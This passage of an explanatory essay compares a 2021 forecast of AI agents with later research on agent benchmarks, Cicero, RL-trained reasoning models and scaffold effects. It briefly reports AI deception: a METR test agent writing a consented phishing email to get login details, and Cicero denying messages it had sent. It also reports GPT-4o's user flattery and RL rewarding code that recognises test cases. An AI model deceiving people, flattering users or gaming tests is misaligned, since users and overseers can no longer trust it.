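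In a third test, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave agents longer and more open-ended jobs. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* studied whether agents could get money and computing power and copy themselves to new machines. The researchers worked at ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Paul Christiano, who had proposed amplification years earlier, was a co-author.

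Researchers built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude, and gave each agent 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest included retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. In 48 runs, the agents solved only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but could not overcome the difficulties they met.

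In one run of more than a hundred actions, an agent had to obtain a student's Harvard login details by sending a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part. The agent could hand work to subagents, each of which started with an empty history. It asked one to research the student but didn't mention Harvard, and the subagent researched someone else with the same name. The agent then wrote an email based on the wrong person's interests. The system had lost track of which student it was targeting when one part passed work to another.

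METR later used larger sets of tasks and measured how long skilled people take to do them. The 2023 set was a pilot with no overall percentage score to compare with those of later agents.

### Four possible causes

The models themselves were part of the problem. The cleanest comparison is in WebArena, where Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same prompts. Without the instruction about impossible tasks, GPT-3.5 completed 6.16% of tasks and GPT-4 completed 14.41%, so the better model more than doubled the success rate but still failed about six out of seven tasks.

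Short context windows also got much of the blame in 2023. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought that the limited window could explain why AutoGPT strayed from its task. The simplest METR agent dropped its earliest actions when the window was full, just like the agent in the illustration. But AutoGPT also failed about 86% of the Level 1 questions in GAIA, most of which need only a few steps. Long web pages could have filled the window sooner than the step count suggests, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the failures. In WebArena, the prompt limited the agent's memory too. It included only the task, the current page and the previous action, so the agent had no full record of what it had already tried. None of the three studies varied the window's length while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much it mattered.

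Poor tools also limited the agents. In GAIA, GPT-4 with plugins did about twice as well at Level 1 as AutoGPT did with its own tools, but a person chose the plugins for each question, so some of the difference comes from human judgement. The METR agents used a text-based browser that sometimes malfunctioned, and they often failed to create accounts on websites.

Finally, nobody had trained these models to act as agents. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to predict text and to be a helpful chatbot, which rarely has to carry out a hundred actions in a row. This could explain why one instruction made GPT-4 give up on so many feasible tasks. Kinniment and colleagues expected fine-tuning to produce substantially better agents, even if it wasn't aimed at the researchers' own tasks. In 2023 this was mostly a prediction, although the small experiments in *ReAct* supported it.

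In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo named two of the four causes, weak models and the lack of training for the job. He also said that early systems lose the thread, which a short context window can cause, but he attributed this to a wandering stream of thought and didn't mention that an agent might no longer have the relevant text. He said nothing about poor tools. His diagnosis fits the phishing run and what many AutoGPT users reported. It doesn't fit the most common error in WebArena, where the agent gave up too soon, and it explains little about failures on the short questions in GAIA.

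### Popularity and usefulness

AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and people used it for market research, podcast outlines and recipes. Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in October 2023. A month later, Mialon and colleagues reported that AutoGPT had answered fewer than 5% of their questions. These events closely match what Kokotajlo had imagined for 2023.

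Using AutoGPT for errands was also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. In the illustration above, a call with a full history, using 7,000 tokens of input and perhaps 300 of output, would cost about 23 cents. Fifty such calls would cost about $11.40, nearly as much as the USB stick. Avram Piltch, who reviewed AutoGPT for the website Tom's Hardware, thought it might be too autonomous to be useful, because it didn't ask users to clarify what they wanted or let them correct it along the way. Participants in the chaining study had been able to make such corrections.

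Still, AutoGPT was only one program, and its popularity on GitHub mainly reflects how many programmers were curious about it. None of these studies counted how many 2023 apps worked. Apps that used a model to summarise or draft text, and left the rest to a person, had already found paying customers by 2021. Kokotajlo's claim that most apps would not work yet is therefore well supported for programs meant to finish a job on their own, but remains untested for apps in general.

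## From prompted chains to models trained to act

AutoGPT and the other agents of 2023 ran on models that nobody had trained to act as agents. In *What 2026 looks like*, developers do this kind of training with the board game Diplomacy. They use RL to train a whole system on games from a website with a million players, then reuse the method for assistants.

Developers did go on to train language models by RL to carry out long tasks, but Diplomacy had almost no part in it.

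### Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all give their orders at once. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies, but promises are not binding.

Noam Brown, a Meta researcher (not the Brown who led the GPT-3 paper), began working on Diplomacy in 2019 and expected success to take a decade, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*. Kokotajlo guessed four years in 2021. Meta's program Cicero was playing well against people in the autumn of 2022, little more than a year after his post.

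Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explained in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) how Cicero produces a message:

1. A planner predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far.

2. The planner chooses orders for Cicero and the orders it would like the other player to give. The researchers called this combination an intent.

3. A language model writes a message that fits the intent. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with an ally's help, the message might ask for support there.

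4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version at the end of the turn.

The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, about one sixty-fifth as many as GPT-3. Meta trained it on text from the internet and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played on the website webDiplomacy. When expert players rated its messages in 126 situations, 93% were consistent with the plan if the model had information about both the board and the plan, compared with 76% if it had neither, and the share that were notably good was 37%, compared with 21%.

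The planner learned partly by self-play, which means that the program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. Self-play alone doesn't work well in Diplomacy. An earlier program that was superhuman in two-player versions did badly in games with several people, because its habits didn't match what human allies expected. Cicero's planner therefore assumed that each player *i* tries to maximise

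U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

π_i is the player's policy, a probability for each set of orders the player could give, and π_−i stands for everyone else's policies. The first term, u_i, is how well the player can expect to do. τ_i is what a person would probably do in that position after those conversations, which Meta estimated from human games. D_KL measures how far the policy departs from this human behaviour, and λ sets the penalty for doing so. The planner predicts typical human moves when λ is large, and strong moves when λ is small, even if few people would make them.

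Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An equal split among seven players would be 14.3% each. Cicero finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and came second among the 19 who played at least five. These results are close to the play on a par with human experts that Kokotajlo had predicted, although a fast online league isn't the strongest competition available.

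Meta didn't tell the other players which games included an AI. Noam Brown recalled in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 podcast episode, that Cicero sometimes denied having written a message that was still visible in the chat. Opponents assumed they were playing a person who was tired, drunk or teasing them. The team worried that players who knew about the bot would look for it and find it. Kokotajlo told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating" because its opponents weren't told. As he remembered it, the team also thought that players who knew could talk Cicero into giving up its resources. Brown's account supports the first worry but doesn't mention the second. Cicero's ranking reflects games against people who mostly took it for a person.

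Cicero's advantage also seems to have come more from planning than from talking. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its human opponents but was poor at persuasion and deception. Kokotajlo had imagined Diplomacy programs that would often lie because developers trained them to. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, as saying that it generally didn't lie about its moves, because Meta had tied its messages to its plans.

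Cicero had the structure that Kokotajlo described but not the training, because Meta never trained the whole system on whether it won. It combined a pretrained language model with several other neural networks, and code passed results between them. Meta used RL only for the planner. The language model learned by imitating people, since simulating whole conversations during RL would have taken an enormous amount of compute.

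### Why Diplomacy did not lead to assistants

After Cicero came out, Kokotajlo commented under his 2021 post that the Diplomacy milestone had come sooner than he expected but in a less generalisable way. Cicero's planner needs a list of legal orders and an estimate of how good each position is. Someone buying a USB stick online has no such list of moves, since they can click on anything, and no score to show whether the purchase is going well. The planner also depended on a large collection of human games, and few jobs have a comparable record.

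Self-play is also hard to use outside games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as Go, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Noam Brown told Latent Space that this strategy stops being useful in other settings, where the same training can produce strange behaviour. Helping a user is one of those settings, because the assistant has no opponent.

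The forecast for 2026 was that models would train on more and more games, including video games they play with users. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had overlooked the cost. Processing the images from a video game takes a lot of tokens, and an assistant that can play Minecraft wouldn't bring in much more money.

By 2025, general-purpose models could play Diplomacy with no special training. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, though the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders as invalid. No people took part, so the results don't show whether any of these models could match Cicero. They do show that general training can produce some skill at Diplomacy. Kokotajlo had expected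 the reverse, that models would gain general skill from Diplomacy.

In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said he had been "totally wrong" about Diplomacy as the path to agents. He had expected developers to combine the game-playing RL of the 2010s with language models by adding games to the training. He said developers did combine the two, but they built their own RL environments out of mathematics, coding and web-research problems.

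### Problems with checkable answers

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering. Noam Brown, who had moved to OpenAI from Meta, and two other o1 researchers discussed the model in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

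Brown gives Sudoku as an example of a problem where longer thinking helps. A Sudoku puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check, as are many mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. RL can use the result of the check as a reward, like the final score in a game, so a person doesn't have to judge every attempt.

Brown compared o1 with AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best humans when it had to move immediately. But its search method worked for Go and not for poker. o1's chain of thought is ordinary text, so the same training method can cover algebra, programming and many other subjects.

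Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and the company had built several special-purpose systems for it. A model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. When it got stuck, it would now write in its chain of thought that something was wrong and go back to look for another approach. The researchers called this backtracking, and Lightman had doubted he would ever see it in a model that only predicts the next token.

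Kokotajlo had forecast that in 2024 models' notes to themselves would wander. Backtracking addresses this problem because a model that can notice its mistakes doesn't have to avoid all of them. o1 is therefore good evidence that training could fix some of the early problems, although this account comes from the people who built it. It fits less well with the forecast that experts would invent ever cleverer bureaucracies, since one model with general training beat the systems that experts had designed for the task.

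OpenAI's o3, from 2025, could also search the web while it worked on an answer. Brown told Latent Space that it had largely replaced Google search for him and could research a question in about three minutes. Critics often argue that RL won't work well for tasks like writing a long report, which, unlike web research tasks such as the GAIA questions, has no single right answer that is easy to check. Brown replied that OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, was popular and very good even though nobody has a simple test for the best report.

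That is a fair reply to the claim that reasoning models can do only mathematics and code, but it doesn't explain how they learned to write good reports. A model might learn to search by training on questions with short answers, then use the skill for longer work. Popularity is also a weak test of accuracy, because readers who could easily spot the errors in a report would have less need for it.

### One training episode

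Developers publish little about how they train coding agents. The following example is invented and much simpler than real training, but it shows the basic steps. Suppose a shopping site uses this function to recommend a product:

```
def cheapest(offers):
    return min(offers, key=lambda o: o.price)
```

The task is: "The site recommends items that are out of stock. Return the cheapest item in stock, or None if there isn't one."

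The training program gives eight copies of the model the same task, each with its own copy of the site's code. Each model runs in an agent loop and can read files, edit them and run programs. One model opens the file and adds a condition to leave out items that are out of stock. It then tries the function on a list with nothing in stock, and the function crashes because `min` can't find the smallest item in an empty list. The model adds a line to return None when nothing is in stock, then stops.

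The training program now runs tests that the model hasn't seen. In one test the cheapest item is out of stock, and in another every item is. Older tests check that the rest of the site still works.

**The reward.** An attempt earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose the eight attempts turn out like this:

| Number of attempts | Did the model try a list with nothing in stock? | Result | Reward | Reward minus the average |
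|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | All tests pass | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | Yes | An older test fails | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | No | The function crashes | 0 | −0.25 |

The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting it shows which attempts went better than usual for this task.

**The update.** Training changes the model's parameters, θ, in the direction

Σ_i (r_i − r̄) Σ_t ∇_θ log p(token_t | everything before it)

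Here r_i is the reward for attempt *i*, and r̄ is the average reward. The second sum covers every token the model wrote in that attempt, including its reasoning and commands but not the test output. The gradient, ∇_θ, gives the change in parameters that would make a token more likely. The formula therefore makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

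To see the size of the effect, pretend that one number, z, controls whether the model tries the empty case, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start z is 0 and p is 50%. The four attempts that tried it have a total of 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1, and the four that didn't have a total of −1. The slope of log p is 0.5 for trying it and −0.5 for not trying it, so the average push on z is

(0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1)) / 8 = 0.125

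With a step size of 1, z rises to 0.125 and p to about 53%, so a single task changes the habit only slightly. A real update spreads the change over billions of parameters. Over many thousands of tasks, these small changes can lead the model to check its own work routinely.

The reward doesn't show which steps helped. Two of the attempts made the right check but weren't rewarded because they broke something else. Errors like this tend to average out over many tasks, but a job with hundreds of actions provides much less information about each action. The tests also have to be good, because if a model can pass by writing code that recognises the test cases, training will reinforce that too. Shopping is harder to check than code, because a buyer may not find out that a USB stick is counterfeit until it arrives.

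In this example, one neural network reads the files, plans, writes code and checks it, and RL trains that network on the outcome of the whole job. This is much closer than Cicero to Kokotajlo's idea of training the whole system by RL, but further from his idea of a bureaucracy with many learned components. So his prediction was more accurate about training than about structure, at least for agents that work alone.

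### Longer runs and bigger models

For a given model, the computation needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. An answer that takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning needs about 100 times as much computation as one that takes 500. Developers can also use more inference compute by generating several answers and choosing among them, or by letting an agent take more steps.

When Noam Brown was still at Meta, he told Imbue, an AI company, that researchers were scaling up training while the cost of running a model stayed fixed. This soon changed. Sequoia Capital recorded the interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* after an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The interviewer said that in roughly a year, models had gone from reasoning about mathematics for a tenth of a minute to about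 100 minutes. That thousandfold increase matches Kokotajlo's prediction for 2025 that developers would make models "run longer" before giving an answer.

Test scores are also harder to interpret when models use different amounts of inference compute. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a lecture by Brown, Liu points out that a single score doesn't show how much compute a model used. A model that scores 80% after an hour may not be better than one that scores 70% after a minute.

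Kokotajlo's line that making models bigger is "not what's cool anymore" is partly about fashion, and a story Brown told Latent Space gives that part some support. A colleague of his left OpenAI before o1's release, thinking the company was overrating its reasoning research. When o1 came out, the colleague's new employer changed its whole research plan to follow OpenAI's approach.

The prediction does less well as a claim about what improves models. Brown thinks a model needs a certain level of ability before longer thinking helps. He doubts it would have helped GPT-2, and compares trying it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. The podcast's hosts suggested that o1 needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o first, though they acknowledged that nobody had tested this. Size alone wasn't enough either. Brown says GPT-4.5, a very large model that answered without a long chain of thought, still made mistakes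 at tic-tac-toe.

Developers also kept building bigger models. Collier pointed out that some came out in 2024, a year for which the forecast predicted no substantially bigger models, and Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that larger training runs still brought improvements. The claim that models would have trillions of parameters by 2025 is hard to check, because the leading American companies generally don't publish their models' sizes. Longer runs became a second source of progress, but they depended on bigger models.

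Letting a model think longer costs money for computing power, and Brown also worries about time. Researchers can test a model that answers in seconds many times a day, but each test of a model that thinks for three weeks takes three weeks. He considers this the strongest argument that progress will be slower than many people expect. But he also says newer models get more out of the same amount of thinking.

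### SWE-bench from 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems. University researchers released it in October 2023 with 2,294 problems from GitHub. For each one, the system gets the code and a description of what is wrong, and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2%. It had to write its fix in a single response, without running any code, so the low score partly reflects how the researchers used it.

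In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of 500 problems that people had checked. GPT-4o solved about a third of them at the time. Developers began to report scores on it with each major model release, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

OpenAI then stopped using SWE-bench Verified, as its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models. It audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

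Suppose the request in the shopping example hadn't specified what to return when nothing is in stock. A programmer could reasonably make the function report an error, but it would then fail a test that checks for None.

The audit covered 138 problems, so at least 82 had faulty tests. A system that solved all the other problems and failed these would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best systems were already close to that, so the slow progress at the end is weak evidence about whether coding agents had stopped improving. The 59.4% can't be applied to the rest of the set, though, because OpenAI chose to audit the problems that were hardest for models.

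The other flaw could make scores too high. The problems and their solutions were public, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of them. The two flaws can interact, since a model that reproduces the original solution from its training data may pass a faulty test that would reject a different correct solution. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. All of the older benchmark's problems come from 12 projects written in Python.

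These flaws make small differences between recent models nearly meaningless. They matter less for the rise from a third to about four-fifths in a year and a half, which is large and consistent with how useful coding agents are in practice. The cause of the rise is harder to identify, because developers also trained larger models, used more RL on coding tasks, let models think for longer and improved the programs around them during that period. SWE-bench scores support Kokotajlo's broad claim that better models and more training would fix many early failures, but they can't show how much each change contributed.

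### Data from products and learning in use

One of Kokotajlo's two smaller claims about training was the hope that working apps would yield training data. Cicero is an early example of something similar, since its language model learned from games on a website people already used. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI releases models partly to learn how people use them and to improve its research and products, though this could mean studying the results without training on them.

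In a clearer case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode closely resembles Kokotajlo's example of the stalling chatbot.

Kokotajlo himself says, however, that developers built training environments for the agents of 2025, so product data, such as users' clicks, does not seem to have been the main input. A test can show whether code works rather than whether a user liked an answer, and developers can run it millions of times without any users.

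The other claim was that by 2025 researchers would be working out how to make bureaucracies "do online learning better". Online learning usually means continually updating a system's parameters as new data comes in. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported something close to this in September 2025. It recorded which of its model's suggestions programmers accepted, used RL to update the model, and released new versions within hours. Its new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

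Code completion suits this method because users accept or ignore each suggestion within seconds. Most general assistants appear to keep the same parameters until their developer releases a new version. They adapt to a user mainly by saving notes and adding them to later prompts. This relies on in-context learning, which GPT-3 could already do. An assistant that buys a USB stick with the wrong plug on Monday will avoid the mistake on Tuesday only if it has saved a note about the plug and the note is in the prompt.

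## How much the scaffold adds to the model

SWE-bench scores alone don't show how much of their rise came from better models and how much from better programs around them. The program around a model, which developers call a scaffold or harness, supplies the prompts and tools, controls how much of the history the model receives, and ends the run. Kokotajlo's hand-designed bureaucracies are one kind of scaffold, and a plain agent loop is another. On the strict reading, his forecast holds only if the assistants of 2026 do clearly worse in a plain loop.

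### Two imperfect comparisons

Researchers can test how much the model or the scaffold matters by changing one and keeping the other fixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects examples of both tests from SWE-bench. In one version of a scaffold called SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of the problems and the newer Claude Opus 4 solved 73.2%, a gain of about 24 percentage points from changing the model. GPT-4o solved 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in another scaffold, Agentless, a gain of about 16 points from changing the scaffold.

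Comparisons that keep the model and change the scaffold often also change the tools, the time limit and the number of tokens. One team may also have spent months tuning its scaffold to the benchmark. A scaffold can also contain some of the answers. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which compares models and scaffolds on nine benchmarks, discarded its results for one customer-service scaffold because test data had leaked into it.

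When two models are compared using the same scaffold, the scaffold may suit one better than the other. Step-by-step instructions that help a weak model can hinder a strong one.

The biggest problem with both comparisons is that developers now train models to act in agent loops, each with its own tools and its own way of handling old history. A model that learned to edit code with a tool that replaces one line at a time may make mistakes in a scaffold whose tool expects the whole file, and those mistakes may have little to do with programming. Putting the model back in a familiar scaffold would raise its score, but part of that gain would come from the training.

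### When the two effects don't add up

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The HAL team built a scaffold called CORE-Agent to compare models on the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini later ran the benchmark with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each of two Anthropic models solved in each scaffold, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*.

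| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 (51%) | 19 (42%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 (42%) | 35 (78%) |

Opus 4.1 solved 23 tasks in CORE-Agent. Changing only the scaffold reduces that to 19, and so does changing only the model. If the effects added up, making both changes would leave 15 tasks solved, but the actual number is 35. The gain of 16 tasks, from 19 to 35, appears with whichever change is made second, so a developer would credit it to the scaffold after upgrading the model first, or to the model after switching scaffolds first.

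Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use a formula that separates these effects. Leaving out the variation between repeated runs, the score of model *m* in harness *h* is

y_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

Here μ is the average over all the cells, α_m is the model's average minus μ, and β_h is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction, γ_mh, is the part of a cell's score that those three terms don't account for. In the table, μ is 24 tasks. Opus 4.5 and Claude Code each average 27, so α and β are both 3. The three terms add up to 30 tasks, but the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code is 35, so the interaction is 5, which is larger than either of the separate effects.

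Each cell is a single run, so the differences of four tasks could be partly chance. The jump from 19 to 35 is much harder to explain by chance. On the same leaderboard, no entry for Opus 4.1 with a larger reasoning budget scored above 42%. The automatic grading made mistakes. After the team corrected them by hand, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 95%, but the correction covers only that cell, so the table uses the automatic scores throughout.

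In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the HAL team said it wasn't sure what caused the jump and suggested two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped older models and hindered newer ones.

Later results don't fit either explanation neatly. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues corrected the benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) and ran more models on the resulting 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's advantage in Claude Code over CORE-Agent shrank to three tasks. The newer Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code. But GPT-5.4 solved only 20 in CORE-Agent, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own Codex CLI.

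The run logs show part of what went wrong for GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, where it read answers off an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. That worked well if the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time if the agent had abandoned the code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* concludes that model and scaffold effects are "not cleanly separable". Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in each of CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but its results differed between the two on 12 tasks.

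### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the history gets too long.

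OpenAI had tested the same features in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The imaginary AutoGPT run lost the user's remark about the USB-C plug in much the same way.

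Astra's headline scores come from different reasoning settings, since it did best at maximum effort in the Standard harness and at high effort in the Adapter. At equal settings, the Adapter's advantage ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 81 at low effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Standard scores look noisy, because Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

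Better models raised scores even more than the harness did. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of its paper on the benchmark. Astra's score with the Standard harness, the comparable figure, was about 62 points higher six months later. Some news reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, but that gap reflects both a new model and a new harness.

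As in the CORE-Bench table, the split between models and scaffolds depends on which change comes first, so the 62 and 37 points can't be treated as their separate contributions. Working out the split would require the score of a model from March with similar memory features.

ARC Prize and OpenAI also disagree about which harness is the right baseline. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should solve the games through the minimal interface, and that this interface allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning and summaries. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an effect of similar size. The Adapter score is the better guide to what an assistant can do in practice.

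The Adapter lets the model keep notes to itself, but it doesn't divide the game into steps or give the model any strategy, so neither harness offers much support for hand-designed bureaucracies.

### A bureaucracy that beat the bare models

The clearest success for Kokotajlo's original design comes from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. Johan Land, an independent researcher, submitted a system in December 2025 that combined three companies' models. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes how it works:

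1. The program collects up to 29 solutions. Some prompts give the puzzle as text and others as a picture, and others ask for code that transforms the grid. If the early solutions agree, the program stops there.

2. Three separate calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the solutions, including the reasoning behind them, and picks the best two. A judge can also combine parts of several solutions into a new one.

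3. Ordinary code gives two points to each judge's first choice and one to the second, then submits the two grids with the most points.

This is a bureaucracy even on the strict reading, and it scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. ARC Prize tests models on this benchmark without tools or a scaffold, and the best of them at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90. Land's abstract lists Gemini 3 Pro among the standalone models, at 54.0%, but his table shows that score came from another scaffold, built by the company Poetiq.

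The lead of 18.7 points is large, but clever arrangement doesn't account for all of it. Land's system used three companies' models and cost about 20 times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more test grids out of 167 than a simple majority vote over the same solutions would have, a gain of about four points. So most of the lead probably came from making many varied attempts. Varying the attempts still took some design, because text, pictures and code led the models to different ideas, but that design is much simpler than a chain of specialised functions.

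### A hundred lines of Python

Results in programming are strong evidence against elaborate designs. Mini-SWE-agent is a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that, with Claude Opus 4.5, Mini-SWE-agent solved 76.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenHands, a much richer scaffold, solved 77.6%, or four more problems.

This comes close to the test the strict reading requires, and the simple scaffold did almost as well as the elaborate one. Much of the ability to plan and check a fix now appears to come from the model itself.

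A bad scaffold can still lower a model's score. HAL ran several models on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with both SWE-agent and a generalist scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Together with the mini-SWE-agent result, this suggests that having a few suitable tools matters more for a coding scaffold than having a complicated structure.

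### Several models in several scaffolds

A single pair of scores can mislead, so some researchers run every model they test in every scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in all. The tasks included calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient histories. The researchers kept the time limit, the context window and the way they ran each model the same.

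The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. For example, Google's Gemma 4 answered 77% of the patient-history questions correctly in Codex and 49% in another harness, ZeroClaw. No harness was best throughout. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how accurate it was on the questions answered in every harness. A harness can therefore help a lot just by getting the agent to finish, even if it doesn't improve the agent's reasoning.

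The figure of a quarter depends on the models and tasks in the study. All five were moderately sized models with openly available parameters. If Wang and colleagues had included one very weak model, more of the variation would have come from the models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses an agent leaderboard with a wider range of tests. It attributes about 33% of the variation to the difficulty of individual tasks and 26% to differences between benchmarks, and finds only a small interaction between model and scaffold.

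*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds across five recent models. The first is a plain ReAct loop. In the second, the model writes a plan and then carries it out in a fresh prompt. In the third, separate prompts make the model act as planner, worker and reviewer. The results didn't support Starace's prediction, published in advance, that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder Level 2 questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

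The structured designs beat the plain loop by 28 points, which is evidence for Kokotajlo's strict bureaucracies. But the plain loop also had different tools, with a full web browser instead of a search tool. The 28-point figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money. This may have made written plans more useful than they would be in normal use, because a reasoning model already writes its own plan.

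In a much smaller test, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67%, but each score came from only 15 tasks, so the highest and lowest scores differ by four tasks.

### Designing scaffolds by hand and by search

Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that experts would work on "cleverer and cleverer bureaucracy designs". People do work on scaffolds. Anthropic maintains Claude Code, OpenAI maintains Codex, and independent researchers like Land build their own. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study.

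It is less clear that the designs get cleverer, since a lot of good scaffold design seems to consist of removing things. Land found that his system did worse when he prescribed how the models should reason or had them repeatedly refine the same solution, because both reduced the variety of ideas. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

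Researchers have also tried to automate the design work. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, in which a language model, called the meta agent, writes the code for other agents:

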